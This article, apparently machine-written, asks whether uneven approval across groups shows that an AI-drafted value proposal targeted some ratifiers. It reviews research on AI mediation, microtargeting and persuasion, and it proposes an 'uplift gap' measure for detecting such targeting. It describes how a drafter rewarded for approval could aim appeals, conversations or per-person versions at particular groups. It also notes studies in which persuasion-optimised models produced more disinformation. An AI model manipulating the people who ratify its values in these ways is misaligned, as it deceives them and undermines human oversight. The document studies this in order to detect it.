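# Uneven approval across groups as a sign that an AI-drafted value proposal was aimed at some of its ratifiers

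## AI-drafted values, the people who approve them, and persuasion aimed at some of them

A company or public body can have an AI system write a value proposal, which is a statement of values or rules for an AI system to follow, and let people decide whether to adopt it. The AI system that writes the proposal is the drafter. The people whose votes or ratings help decide whether it is adopted are the ratifiers. The approval rule sets the condition for adoption, such as a majority overall or a majority in every group.

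An AI-drafted value proposal may win approval because its appeals persuade some groups of ratifiers, such as the young, the devout or the anxious, and not because the ratifiers hold the values in it. Approval might then be higher in the groups the appeals targeted. It is harder to say whether uneven approval is good evidence of targeting, because groups also disagree about values for reasons unrelated to the drafter.

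Written values matter in AI largely because of a training method called Constitutional AI. A model first learns from answers it has revised using a list of written principles, the constitution. It then goes through reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever earns a high score, with scores based on the constitution instead of human labels. *Living constitutions* (2026) points out that people can read, cite and argue with such a document, and they can also vote on it.

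### Why let an AI write the draft

AI is usually used to draft value statements because there are so many opinions to combine. Public consultation is slow. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) note that the United States took 20 years to reform its rules for allocating donor kidneys, though doctors and patient groups came to praise the result. A language model can turn a thousand opinions into a common statement in seconds. *Habermolt* (2026) attributes the remaining limit to the participants, who still have to read, write and come back as the discussion moves on. People's time also limits checking. Few people could compare a synthesis of a thousand opinions with the originals, and Tessler, Evans and colleagues ask how anyone would notice that a statement was based on opinions nobody gave. As drafting gets easier, the process relies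 more on a vote by people who have read only the result.

An older reason concerns authority. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) argued that the programmers of a very powerful AI should not write their own moral principles into it, because they may be wrong and deserve no larger vote than anyone else. He proposed that the AI should work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. The proposal leaves open how anyone would catch a mistake in the AI's answer.

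Tessler, Evans and colleagues treat an AI's statements as proposals that participants may criticise, refine, approve or reject, so people make the final decision. People can also supply the text. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers collected principles from about a thousand people on Polis, a platform where participants submit statements and vote on one another's, and then narrowed the principles to 75. Because the principles came from participants, this approach leaves less room for machine-written appeals.

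### What people approved in three designs

Yudkowsky considered appointing a Last Judge, a person chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness. Before anyone set the machine irrevocably in motion, the judge would look at the outcome it predicted and return one bit, 1 or 0. The judge could stop the machine but could not edit the result: "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." The judge therefore approves a predicted outcome rather than a text, and because there is only one judge, there are no groups to compare. The proposal is hypothetical, and Yudkowsky was unsure whether the safeguard would be necessary. A later reply, *The proposal to add a last judge to an AI*, objects that an off switch does not remove the need to work out what the machine should aim at.

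In his essay, Yudkowsky would allow the programmers about three tries at a procedure that passes, which he counted as 1.6 bits of influence over the future (the base-2 logarithm of three). He used the word gerrymandering for flipping through many solutions to find one that suits oneself. In a real vote, a drafter that may resubmit until the ratifiers agree gains influence in the same way. A yes on the sixteenth version is weaker evidence that people hold the values in it than a yes on the first, because the drafter has had fifteen rounds of votes to find wording that passes.

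The Habermas Machine is the best-documented working draft-and-approve system. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built it at Google DeepMind and ran it with more than 5,000 participants in the United Kingdom, mostly in groups of about five. Each participant privately wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model then generated candidate group statements. A second model, the personalized reward model, predicted how each member would rank the statements, and the system combined those rankings as in a ranked-choice election.

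The participants approved specific statements about British policy. They rated how far they agreed with each statement and how good its argument was, then ranked the statements. They wrote critiques of the winner, rated and ranked a revised set, and chose between the first winner and the revised one. The machine's statements won 56% of the preferences, against 44% for statements by human mediators, who could earn a cash bonus. However, nobody offered the statements as rules for an AI system, and the votes were not binding.

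*Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) is closer in subject. Bell and colleagues used a language model to turn people's written reasons and values into candidate principles, grouped and summarised these, and kept ten as a constitution for an AI system. They then asked 51 people to compare it with another AI-generated constitution, which an earlier method had inferred from people's choices between pairs of answers, without their reasons. Of the 51, 41 preferred the new constitution for their own use and 40 preferred it for governing AI behaviour across the United States, but they had no option to reject both. Bell and colleagues say their constitutions are only candidates, which the people concerned should still discuss and ratify.

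### Why a reward for approval is also a reward for persuasion

Training a model on approval ratings reinforces whatever in its text raises approval. A text can raise approval by stating what people already think, by changing what they think, or by changing only how they feel while they fill in the form. The rating combines these effects, so they can't be separated using the training signal alone.

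The Habermas Machine shows how hard it is to separate mediation from persuasion, even in a careful study. According to a press report that the blog Equality by Lot (2024) reposted, Tessler said that the model "was not trained to be persuasive but to act as a mediator". That describes the model's purpose, but Tessler, Bakker and colleagues trained it to write statements that the group would endorse as strongly as possible.

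There is decent evidence that the statements represented people. On a measure of position computed from the text, 96% of the statements fell within the range of the group's opinions. Minorities made up 29% of members on average and had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements, rising to 0.36 after the critiques. But participants' views also shifted over the sessions, and the margin between the two sides of a question grew by about eight percentage points on average. It did not grow when participants only read and rated one another's opinions.

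Tessler, Bakker and colleagues checked whether slanted statements had caused the movement, and found no relation between how often a group saw statements leaning towards the majority and how far its members shifted that way. This is reassuring about slant for or against a policy but less informative about appeals to groups of people, since a statement that takes a middle position on the retirement age can still contain a paragraph written to please pensioners. Some critics object to the goal of consensus itself. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with the autonomy that deliberation ought to express.

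In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) optimised language models to win over simulated audiences. In the election setting, a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric. Such behaviour appeared even when the models were explicitly instructed to stay truthful. The voters were simulated, and the models were competing with rivals, whereas a lone drafter of values has none. Still, the result makes it unwise to assume that a drafter rewarded for approval will represent people's values just because it is instructed to be honest.

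### Three routes to uneven appeal

Targeted persuasion uses appeals chosen for particular groups. A drafter could do this in three ways, each requiring different information.

An AI drafter can aim at several groups with a single text that everyone votes on, by including an argument for each group. Suppose a proposal commits an AI system never to help track a person's movements without consent. The draft might defend this in separate sentences as a limit on government, as protection from violent former partners, and as respect for elderly people. To write such a text, the drafter needs to know what persuades each group and roughly how many of its members will vote. It doesn't need to know the ratifiers' names or which group each one belongs to. Under a simple majority rule, it also helps to know which groups' votes the proposal doesn't need.

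Writing different lines to appeal to different groups can limit its own success, because each group also reads the lines written for the others and may dislike them. There is also no sharp boundary between this tactic and the innocent practice of giving several true reasons for one commitment, as any sensible committee does. It becomes a problem when people approve a commitment because of the reasons attached to it but would reject it if they saw it without them.

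The Habermas Machine works with finer information than the route requires, because its reward model predicts how each individual will rank the options. In their later paper, Tessler, Evans and colleagues report that the simulated election, which is built on those predictions, was the part of the system most responsible for high endorsement. This is not evidence of targeting, but it does mean that a drafter who wanted to target people would want the same knowledge that helps a fair mediator do its job well.

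*Separate explanations or conversations.* The ratifiers all vote on one text, but each of them first receives a personal explanation of it or discusses it with an AI system. The drafter, or the assistant that speaks for the draft, has to know something about each reader, such as their age, occupation, politics or worries. It may get this information from a profile or from what the person says. In the Habermas Machine experiments, each participant submitted a private paragraph of about 65 words on every question, with reasons, although the machine answered the whole group with a common statement.

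Tessler, Evans and colleagues discuss AI coaches that would help individual participants form and express their views, and they warn that any interaction that builds rapport carries added risks of manipulation. Coaching also lacks a check that applies to a common text, because no other group reads the conversation.

An AI drafter that controls who sees which version of a proposal can target ratifiers without writing anything for a particular person. It needs a stock of versions, a prediction of which one each ratifier will like, and a way to deliver it. Matching versions to ratifiers by region or language might be enough. The Habermas Machine generates a stock of candidate statements (32, for example), predicts how each person would rank them, and uses these predictions to choose statements for the group as a whole. The same components could be used to send each member a personal favourite.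 If the members then all voted yes, it would be unclear what they had adopted, since they would have approved different texts.

### Raw gap, uplift and uplift gap

Suppose that 70% of ratifiers under 40 approve a draft and 50% of older ratifiers do. The raw gap is the difference between the two groups' approval rates, here 20 points. It can be calculated directly from the vote count, and it is the obvious figure to be alarmed by.

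To interpret it one has to know how the same groups would have voted on the same commitments without the advocacy. That calls for a plain version, a restatement of the commitments that leaves the persuasion out. A group's uplift is its approval of the draft minus its approval of the plain version. The uplift gap is the difference between two groups' uplifts. Write D for the share of a group that approves the draft, P for the share that approves the plain version, and number the groups 1 and 2:

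- Raw gap = D₁ − D₂
- Uplift of group 1 = D₁ − P₁, and of group 2 = D₂ − P₂
- Uplift gap = (D₁ − P₁) − (D₂ − P₂) = (D₁ − D₂) − (P₁ − P₂)

The last form is the handy one. The uplift gap is the raw gap minus whatever gap already existed on the plain version.

In the earlier example, 70% of the younger group and 50% of the older group approved the draft. If the plain version gets 65% from the younger group and 45% from the older, both uplifts are 5 points and the uplift gap is zero. The younger group just likes these commitments more. If the plain version gets 50% from each group, the advocacy has added 20 points among the young and nothing among the old, so the uplift gap is 20 points. The votes on the draft are the same in both cases, so the raw gap alone can't show whether the advocacy worked better on one group. Equal approval of the draft can't show this either, because the groups may have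 differed widely in their approval of the plain version.

Even the uplift gap measures only an effect, so it can't show that the draft was meant to target the younger group. The draft may have told that group something true and relevant that the plain version left out. But the gap is still the quantity that bears on targeting, and it must be estimated well to separate persuasion from real differences in values.

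### What experiments have tested directly

No published experiment appears to have measured an uplift gap on an AI-drafted value proposal. The closest is the study by Bell and colleagues, but it compared two AI-generated constitutions, so neither text can serve as the plain version. The study also had only 51 people, so splitting them into two groups would leave about 25 answers in each.

In a second survey by Bell and colleagues, a further 50 people rated principles from the two constitutions one at a time, and the large preference for one constitution disappeared. On a five-point scale of personal agreement, principles from the winning constitution averaged 4.43 and those from the losing one 4.57, but the difference was not statistically significant. Bell and colleagues conclude that a constitution's composition affects its approval beyond the effect of its individual principles. Another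 possible explanation is that ratings so close to the top of the scale leave little room for differences, while a side-by-side comparison draws attention to what one text lacks. Under either explanation, a plain version used in such a test has to restate the whole proposal, because clause-by-clause ratings could miss an effect that appears only when people see the entire document.

The Habermas Machine studies also leave open whether the system works equally well for different groups. It did about as well with a demographically representative sample as with volunteers from an online platform, but a good average over a representative sample is compatible with large differences between the groups in it. Tessler, Evans and colleagues write that confirming robust performance across subgroups would require targeted evaluations.

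The rest of the evidence concerns political messages tailored to their readers, models trained on feedback from simulated users, and AI-written fact-checks rated by people of different politics, so applying it to value proposals is an inference. Tailored political messages resemble the second route, the separate explanation, much more than the common text. They also tend to concern issues on which people hold settled positions, whereas many ratifiers will be new to questions such as when an AI system should refuse an order. That might make ratifiers easier to sway than voters, or it might make them read more carefully.

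## How much tailoring to demographic groups has added in experiments

A drafter that knew the age, politics and religion of its ratifiers could try to write for particular groups. Researchers have estimated how much such knowledge adds to persuasion by comparing tailored messages, written with information about the reader, with generic messages, written without it. Some experiments also include mismatched messages, tailored to attributes the reader does not have. In the political experiments, AI-written messages usually moved opinion by several points, and information about the reader added less than a point on average, or nothing.

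### Tailored and generic messages compared

For *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) recruited 8,587 people in the United States through the survey platform Prolific. In July 2023, they used GPT-4, then the strongest publicly available model, to write messages of about 200 words. Each message argued for a position on one of four issues: digital privacy, sanctions against China, support for NATO, or renewable energy.

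Participants first reported ten attributes: age, gender, ethnicity, education, religion, occupation, location, party, ideology and political engagement. The researchers then randomly assigned them to four groups. For the largest group, 64% of the sample, GPT-4 received between one and nine of each person's attributes and wrote a tailored message. Another 16% read a generic message, 10% read a mismatched one, and 10% read nothing, as a control. For the tailored and mismatched messages, the researchers told GPT-4 to suit its arguments, tone and style to the person without mentioning the attributes. Participants then answered five questions about their support for the position.

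The effects below are in percentage points of support, compared with the control group.

| Issue | Tailored | Generic | Mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.02 | 6.37 | 8.03 |
| Sanctions against China | 7.29 | 11.94 | 4.21 |
| Support for NATO | 5.62 | 8.37 | 0.96 |
| Renewable energy | 0.41 | 1.07 | 0.14 |
| All four, weighted by precision | 4.83 | 6.20 | 3.12 |

Across the four issues, generic messages outperformed tailored ones by 1.37 points, a difference that chance could easily produce (P = 0.226). A rough 95% interval, calculated from that P value, runs from 3.6 points in favour of generic messages to just under one point in favour of tailored ones. A large average benefit from tailoring is therefore unlikely, at least with this model and these issues, but a small one is possible.

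Results varied by issue. On China and NATO, the generic messages were more persuasive than the tailored ones by a statistically significant margin. On digital privacy, the tailored messages did better than the generic ones, but not significantly, and mismatched messages did just as well as tailored ones, so the fit between message and reader can't explain the difference. On renewable energy, none of the messages shifted opinion, perhaps because support was already extremely high. The same may often be true of value proposals, since persuasion can add little support in any group when nearly everyone already accepts a commitment.

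Giving GPT-4 more information did not help either. Each additional attribute was associated with a gain of 0.13 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and messages based on one attribute did about as well as messages based on nine. No single attribute was more useful than the others. Readers of tailored messages noticed the tailoring slightly. They were 4.3 points more likely than readers of generic messages to say that the text would persuade someone somewhat similar to themselves, and 3 points more likely to guess that an AI had written it.

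Hackenburg and Margetts offer three explanations. The best case for a position may be one that appeals to people in general. GPT-4 may have had a wrong picture of what particular groups believe. Or it may have known a group's average view and assumed every member held it, which would make its messages stereotyped and off-putting. If the first explanation is right, a drafter using a better model will still gain little from demographic data, but the other two problems might disappear in a model that understands groups better. Hackenburg and Margetts tested one model with one style of prompt, and they suggest reading their result as a lower bound on what language models can do with personal data. Their sample also leaned liberal and Democratic.

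A second American team got a similar result. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments from May 2024, one on immigration with 1,862 people and one on teachers' political views in the classroom with 1,819. GPT-4 argued against the opinion each person had started with. Some participants read a single generic message, some read one tailored to their demographic answers, and others had a six-turn conversation. Most of the treatments, including both kinds of single message, moved attitudes by about 2.5 to 4 points. The researchers had predicted that tailored messages would beat generic ones, but they found no sign of this. The experiments could reliably detect differences of about 1.5 to 2 points, so they could have missed a smaller benefit.

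To see what GPT-4 had changed, Argyle and colleagues also had another model summarise each text's core argument in one sentence, then compared the summaries. The tailored and generic texts differed in presentation but made largely the same arguments. This suited the researchers, who wanted to isolate customisation from the quality of the argument, but it makes their result less informative about a drafter that gives different groups different reasons for the same commitment.

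The most precise estimate comes from *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). It reports three experiments, run between December 2024 and May 2025, in which adults in the United Kingdom talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political positions. The experiments had 76,977 participants in total, but many people took part more than once, so there were 42,357 different individuals. Personalisation added 0.43 points (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64) to a persuasive effect that was 8.5 points without it. No method of personalising added more than one point in any experiment.

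That figure reflects more than demographics. In the simplest method, the researchers gave the model a person's starting attitude and a written explanation of it, but no demographic facts. The other methods involved training, and their data also included items such as age, gender, education and party. Because demographic facts never appeared without the person's own views, the experiment can't show how much of the 0.43 points came from demographics. The comparison may also understate the value of knowing the person, since a model without a profile could still learn about them during the conversation.

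One of the training methods resembles the situation of a drafter rewarded for approval. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict which replies would change a person's mind. At each turn, it chose from at least 12 candidate replies the one it predicted would be most persuasive. When the reward model also had information about the person, persuasion rose by 0.35 to 0.94 points, depending on the models involved, but two of the four estimates were not statistically significant.

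However, Hackenburg and Margetts cite an evaluation by Tappin and colleagues in which targeting by demographic and political attributes had a significant advantage, though only on some issues. According to Argyle and colleagues, Tappin's team tested messages beforehand and used machine learning to select the ones that worked best for particular groups. GPT-4 had to tailor messages to groups without such test results. A drafter that could run trial votes could use the more successful method of testing first.

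*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) tested whether tailored posts raise more money for charity than generic ones. The study sorted Americans into 24 groups by age, gender, politics and religiosity. Each person saw six short social media posts for cancer charities, some written by people and some by GPT-4.5, and could divide a ten-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. In the first experiment, with 658 people, tailored posts raised no more than generic ones. In the second, with 642, tailored posts received 13.7% of the bonus on average and generic posts 11.1%, a significant difference.

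Caffier and colleagues attribute the change to better human writers. In the second experiment, ordinary Americans wrote for their own demographic group, while in the first, academically trained writers had to imagine several groups. But the AI-written posts were the same in both experiments, and the benefit of tailoring in the second did not differ significantly between human and AI posts, so chance may explain the change equally well. GPT-4.5's tailored posts also did no better than its generic ones on likes or rated persuasiveness in either experiment.

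*Sensed but Not Told* (2026), a more recent paper on persuasion by language models, still says large studies find that microtargeting adds little over strong generic prompts. It also cites positive results for messages matched to personality or values, though that evidence is more disputed.

### A text aimed at one group and read by everyone

When everyone reads the same value proposal, the relevant comparison is between a tailored message and a mismatched one, rather than between a tailored message and a generic one. If a drafter aims the whole text at religious ratifiers, those ratifiers read a tailored message and everyone else reads a mismatched one. The uplift gap is then the effect of a tailored message minus the effect of a mismatched one, provided the two groups would otherwise respond alike.

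In the experiment by Hackenburg and Margetts, that difference was 1.71 points across all four issues. It was not statistically significant (P = 0.152), and the P value implies a rough interval from just below zero to about four points. The difference was 4.66 points and highly significant on NATO, but there was no difference on digital privacy.

The NATO result also suggests that tailoring can create such a gap by lowering support in both groups. The tailored messages did worse than generic ones even among the readers they suited, and mismatched messages barely worked at all. A drafter that aimed its text this way would have lost more support in the group it ignored, which would have produced a clear gap. If it only wanted approval, it would have done better with a generic text.

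Caffier and colleagues tested a more extreme mismatch by showing people posts written for the opposite profile. An older, religious, right-leaning man, for example, would see posts meant for young, non-religious, left-leaning women. Mismatched posts reduced donations in the first experiment. In the second, they drew 11.0% of the bonus in donations, about the same as generic posts, so the paper's conclusion that mismatched posts consistently underperform is too strong for donations.

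The penalty for mismatched AI-written posts is clearer in readers' ratings than in their donations. In the second experiment, readers rated the persuasiveness of GPT-4.5's mismatched posts at 4.55 on a seven-point scale, against 4.94 for its generic posts and 4.93 for its tailored ones. The first experiment showed the same pattern. Human-written posts showed no such penalty in the ratings, possibly because GPT-4.5 tailored its posts more heavily to the profile. Approving a value proposal costs the ratifier nothing directly, so these ratings may be a better guide to a vote than the donations are.

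An examiner should therefore expect demographic targeting to produce a small uplift gap, perhaps one or two points, though four or five is possible on some issues. A draft with only a paragraph or two written for a favoured group would presumably produce a smaller gap. These figures are rough for two reasons. The control groups in the political experiments read no argument on the issue, whereas a plain version of a proposal informs its readers and may win some of them over. The experiments also measured average agreement on a scale rather than yes-or-no votes. A two-point shift could change many votes if people are close to undecided, and hardly any if they are not.

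Gaps of this size are hard to detect. With 1,000 ratifiers split equally across two groups and two texts, and approval near 50%, the standard error of the uplift gap is about six percentage points.

### What persuaded people more than tailoring did

The conversations in the British experiments also show that a drafter could gain more by supplying facts and evidence. Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned each model one of eight strategies. Telling the model to use facts and evidence added 2.29 points compared with telling it only to be as persuasive as possible. Moral reframing, which ties a position to the audience's own moral values and is close to what a targeting drafter might try, did 0.78 points worse than that basic instruction. Telling people that others like them agreed made no detectable difference.

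Post-training, the training that follows a model's initial training, could matter even more. Selecting replies with the reward model added 2.32 points to the persuasive effect of open-source models, which started at 7.3 points, but only 0.63 points to that of commercial models, which started at 9.8. Two versions of GPT-4o, which the researchers assumed were the same size, differed by 3.50 points because of the developer's post-training. That difference is about eight times the average effect of personalisation.

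These methods all relied on information. Models were more persuasive when they made more checkable claims, by about 0.30 points per claim. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across the experimental conditions. It is uncertain whether this carries over to value proposals. There are fewer facts to cite for a commitment that an AI system should be honest than in a debate about immigration, although a drafter could still make factual claims about what the commitment would achieve.

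Claims became less accurate as their number increased. Overall, 81% were accurate according to a fact-checking model, whose scores agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. But when the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use information, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other strategies. The reward model lowered accuracy by 2.22 points in the open-source models. However, false claims do not seem to have made the models more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to fabricate information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. The errors look more like a by-product of making as many claims as possible.

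Conversation also made the models more persuasive. A single message from GPT-4o moved people by 6.1 points, and a conversation added another 2.94. For GPT-4.5 the figures were 6.9 and 3.60. Argyle and colleagues found no such advantage for six-turn conversations, but their experiments were much smaller. A drafter that talks to ratifiers one at a time may therefore move them several points more than a single message would, even without prior information about them.

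A month after talking with GPT-4o, participants retained between 36% and 42% of the original shift. If agreement with value proposals fades the same way, a vote held right after the conversation would record much agreement that would be gone a month later.

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of the most persuasive combination of model, training, strategy and personalisation. It moved opinion by 15.9 points on average, mostly through methods that require no information about the reader, and 30% of its claims were inaccurate.

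### Small benefits from tailoring and unequal effects across groups

Groups can respond differently to persuasion even when tailoring adds little. Suppose a drafter has two arguments. Argument A moves younger ratifiers by 10 points and older ones by 3, while argument B moves them by 8 and 2. Argument A is best for both groups, so tailoring by age adds nothing, yet the uplift gap on argument A is 7 points. Tailoring helps only when different groups have different best arguments and the drafter can tell which argument is best for which group.

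An average can also hide a benefit confined to a minority. If personalisation worked on only a fifth of the population, an average gain of 0.43 points would mean a gain of 2.15 points in that fifth.

Hackenburg and Margetts found no significant difference in the effect of tailoring by gender, education, political affiliation, political engagement or religion. However, tailored messages were significantly more persuasive to people aged 46 or older than to younger people. With six traits tested, one such result could be due to chance, but it gives an examiner a reason to include age groups in the comparison. The other five results are weak evidence that tailoring works equally well across those groups, because an experiment large enough to estimate an overall effect may be too small to compare subgroups.

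Argyle and colleagues' breakdown by starting opinion has the same problem. They describe "striking homogeneity" across the treatments, but some of the cells were small. On education, 49 liberals read the generic message and 63 read the tailored one. They also claim only that the different kinds of message worked about equally well within each group. They note that the groups sometimes differed in how far all the messages moved them, as with arguments A and B.

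Hackenburg and colleagues found a small personalisation effect and argue from it that people differ little in how they respond to different messages. This is reasonable as a claim about which message works best for whom, though a model that was poor at tailoring would produce the same result. They also found that weighting the sample to match the British population by age, sex and education left their results on model size substantially unchanged. That is mildly reassuring, since large differences between those groups could have shifted the results.

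Starting opinions made a much bigger difference. In the British experiments, an average conversation moved people by 9.4 points overall, but it moved those who initially disagreed with the position by 15.2 points. This may be partly because they had more room to move towards it.

Demographic groups often start from different opinions, which can create an uplift gap without any tailoring. Suppose an untargeted text moves people who initially disagree by 15 points and everyone else by 5, whatever their age. If 60% of younger ratifiers and 30% of older ones initially disagree, the text moves the young by 11 points on average and the old by 8. That 3-point uplift gap is larger than demographic tailoring would usually be expected to produce.

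## How much tailoring to personality and personal views has added

A drafter might gain more by writing for people's personalities or moral values than for their age or party. In most experiments, readers give slightly higher ratings to messages that suit their psychological traits. Fewer experiments have tested whether such messages change opinions more than generic ones do, and their results conflict.

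Researchers were already studying psychological tailoring when Hackenburg and Margetts published their null result with demographic data. Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz, persuasion researchers at business schools, objected to it in a letter. According to Hackenburg and Margetts's (2024) *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, the letter argued that GPT-4 had not tailored the messages enough and that simple demographic facts were the wrong thing to tailor them to. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) summarises the reasoning behind the second objection, which is that tailoring to an attribute should help only if that attribute matters psychologically to the person. A man of 70 who rarely thinks about his age, for example, has little reason to prefer a text written for pensioners.

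Hackenburg and Margetts accept that GPT-4 tailored its messages only marginally and that their result doesn't show that AI cannot make tailored persuasion work. They expect later experiments to find a benefit. The two sides disagree about whether anyone should have expected demographic tailoring to fail. Hackenburg and Margetts reply that party, race, age and gender strongly shape political attitudes, and that campaigns can get such data but rarely know a voter's personality. The point about data is weaker for value proposals, because an AI company that asked its own users to vote might have their chat histories. In Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* (2026), Teeny describes these histories as a window into private thoughts and feelings.

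Hackenburg and Margetts also point out that they measured changes in attitude, while several of the studies Teeny and Matz cited did not. This difference affects how to read much of the psychological evidence.

### Political ads matched to openness

One of those studies, *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024), concerns openness to experience, a "Big Five" personality trait. People high in openness seek out new experiences, and people low in it are more comfortable with the familiar and traditional.

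The researchers took ten real political ads from a pool of 1,552 that had run on Facebook in the United Kingdom. A language model scored each ad for its likely appeal to open people. British participants, 440 in the first study and 804 in a repeat, rated how persuasive they found each ad on a scale from 1 to 5, then answered 12 questions about their own openness. Simchon and colleagues expressed both scores in standard deviations from the average and took the distance between them:

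- Mismatch = |openness score of the person − openness score of the ad|

Each extra unit of mismatch lowered the rating by 0.07 points in the first study and 0.08 in the second. Both effects were statistically significant. But real ads differ in what they advocate as well as in how they are written, so open people may have preferred the high-openness ads because they favoured the causes.

Two further studies, with about 800 people each, come closer to what a drafter would do. GPT-3 in the first study and ChatGPT in the second rewrote existing ads in two versions, for people high and low in openness, and each participant saw a randomly chosen version of each ad. The effect of mismatch fell to 0.01 points with GPT-3 (not quite significant) and 0.03 with ChatGPT (significant). Rewording an ad for a personality type therefore had less than half the effect found with the real ads. A model that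 writes better might narrow that difference, since ChatGPT's versions differed in openness much more clearly than GPT-3's did.

Simchon and colleagues simulated 100,000 responses to show what such small effects could mean at scale. Going from a typical mismatch to a perfect match moved 2,490 more people past the midpoint of the rating scale, and going from the worst match to the best moved 11,405 more. They describe these people as persuaded, but the participants had only rated the ads and had not reported their opinions on the issues before and after seeing them.

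Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, repeated the comparison in three studies of 666, 432 and 669 people. They recruited only people in the top or bottom 30% for openness, and showed each person ten ads that matched their personality and five that did not. Participants rated the unmatched ads lower by 0.22, 0.15 and 0.17 points on the five-point scale. These were also real ads about different causes, so the same doubt applies.

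Half of the matched ads came with a pop-up. Its final version warned that the ad's style seemed tailored to the reader, probably through psychological microtargeting. The warning lowered ratings by just 0.03 points in each of the first two studies and 0.06 in the third, and only the third effect was statistically significant. Matched ads with a warning still scored higher than unmatched ads in all three studies.

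Carrella and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they conclude that the warnings were practically equivalent to no warning. They treated any effect smaller than 0.126 points as negligible, but the whole advantage of matching was only 0.15 to 0.22 points. In the third study, the warning may have removed about a third of that advantage. Warning ratifiers that a draft may contain appeals to people like them could therefore help a little, but it can't be relied on to cancel the effect of those appeals.

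### Messages written for moral values and other traits

In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) tested more traits in seven studies with 1,788 participants in total. GPT-3 and ChatGPT wrote the messages from one-sentence prompts, such as a request for an iPhone ad for someone "reserved and quiet". In the early studies, readers saw two ads side by side, one for each end of a trait, and chose the one they found more effective.

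Open people and extraverts preferred the phone and trainer ads written for them. Conscientious people preferred theirs for phones but not for trainers, and ads written for agreeableness didn't work for either product. The researchers left out neuroticism because they expected reassuring messages to appeal to calm and anxious people alike. In one study of 471 people, telling some of them that an AI had written the ads for different personalities did not significantly change the results.

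Their most relevant test for value proposals used speeches in favour of climate action. ChatGPT wrote one speech for each of five moral foundations, the concerns people weigh when they judge right and wrong: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Only the moral reasons for the policy changed, as they might in a draft that defends one commitment in several ways. When 192 people divided 100 points among the speeches, those who cared more about fairness, loyalty or authority gave more points to the corresponding speech. The care and purity speeches showed no such pattern. Liberals gave more points than conservatives to the care and fairness speeches combined.

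But dividing points forces people to choose, and a ratifier who liked the fairness speech best could still approve the proposal with any of the other four. Matz and colleagues avoided this in a preregistered study where each of 320 people saw only one version of a phone ad and one version of a climate speech. People still rated the versions that suited them as more effective, with standardised effects of 0.25 for the ad and 0.23 for the speech. But the match made no significant difference to how much they said they would pay for the phone or donate to the politician.

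Only the final study compared tailored messages with generic ones. The researchers invited back 297 people whose personality scores they already had, and ChatGPT wrote ads for each person's most extreme trait. On a seven-point scale, people who first saw a tailored ad for a weekend in Rome rated it 0.43 points higher than others rated the generic ad, and they were willing to pay $117 more for the trip. For trainers, the advantage was 0.17 points and not statistically significant. Matz and colleagues suggest that a trip offers more to personalise than a pair of shoes. A statement of values may also offer a lot to personalise, because one commitment can serve many purposes.

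Across all seven studies, 20 of the 33 effects were significant. In most of them, the researchers couldn't tell whether tailored messages had gained support or mismatched ones had lost it. Either would widen the uplift gap.

In an early trial for the final study, the researchers gave ChatGPT a person's scores on several traits, and it wrote a sentence for openness, then one for extraversion, then one for conscientiousness. If a draft addressed several groups in the same way, readers might notice the separate appeals, though newer models can probably make them less obvious.

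### Ratings of a message and changes of opinion

Almost all of this evidence consists of people's ratings of how persuasive a message is. Simchon and colleagues defend these ratings with a meta-analysis that found a correlation of 0.41 between them and people's attitudes or intentions, which means the ratings account for about 17% of the variation in attitudes or intentions. Carrella and colleagues describe a further objection, that even if ratings correlate with attitudes or intentions among individuals, the message that a group rates as more persuasive may not be the one that persuades it more. In reply they cite a randomised study by Ma and colleagues, in which anti-vaping ads with higher ratings later left people less inclined to vape.

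Ratings of a text are more useful for studying a vote on that text than for studying political opinion. A ratifier may approve a draft because it is pleasant to read and sounds like their own way of thinking, without changing their mind about anything. A rating could pick this up, but asking about their opinions before and after reading would miss it. The scale that Carrella and colleagues used even included whether people liked the ad. Ratings probably overstate how much anyone's values have changed, though.

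### Debates with GPT-4 and the 81.2% figure

The best-known evidence for tailored persuasion by AI comes from a study that measured opinions. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 Americans take part in ten-minute text debates. Each person argued an assigned side of a question, such as whether students should wear school uniforms, against either GPT-4 or another participant. Some opponents were given the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The study therefore tested demographic tailoring in conversation and provides no direct evidence about tailoring to personality, although Salvi and colleagues expected psychological data to have a stronger effect.

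Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate. GPT-4 with personal data raised the odds of greater agreement with the opponent's side by 81.2% (95% interval 26.0% to 160.7%) compared with a human opponent who had no personal data. This figure combines the effect of replacing a person with GPT-4 and the effect of giving GPT-4 the data. GPT-4 without the data raised the odds by 21.9% compared with the human opponents, but that difference was not significant.

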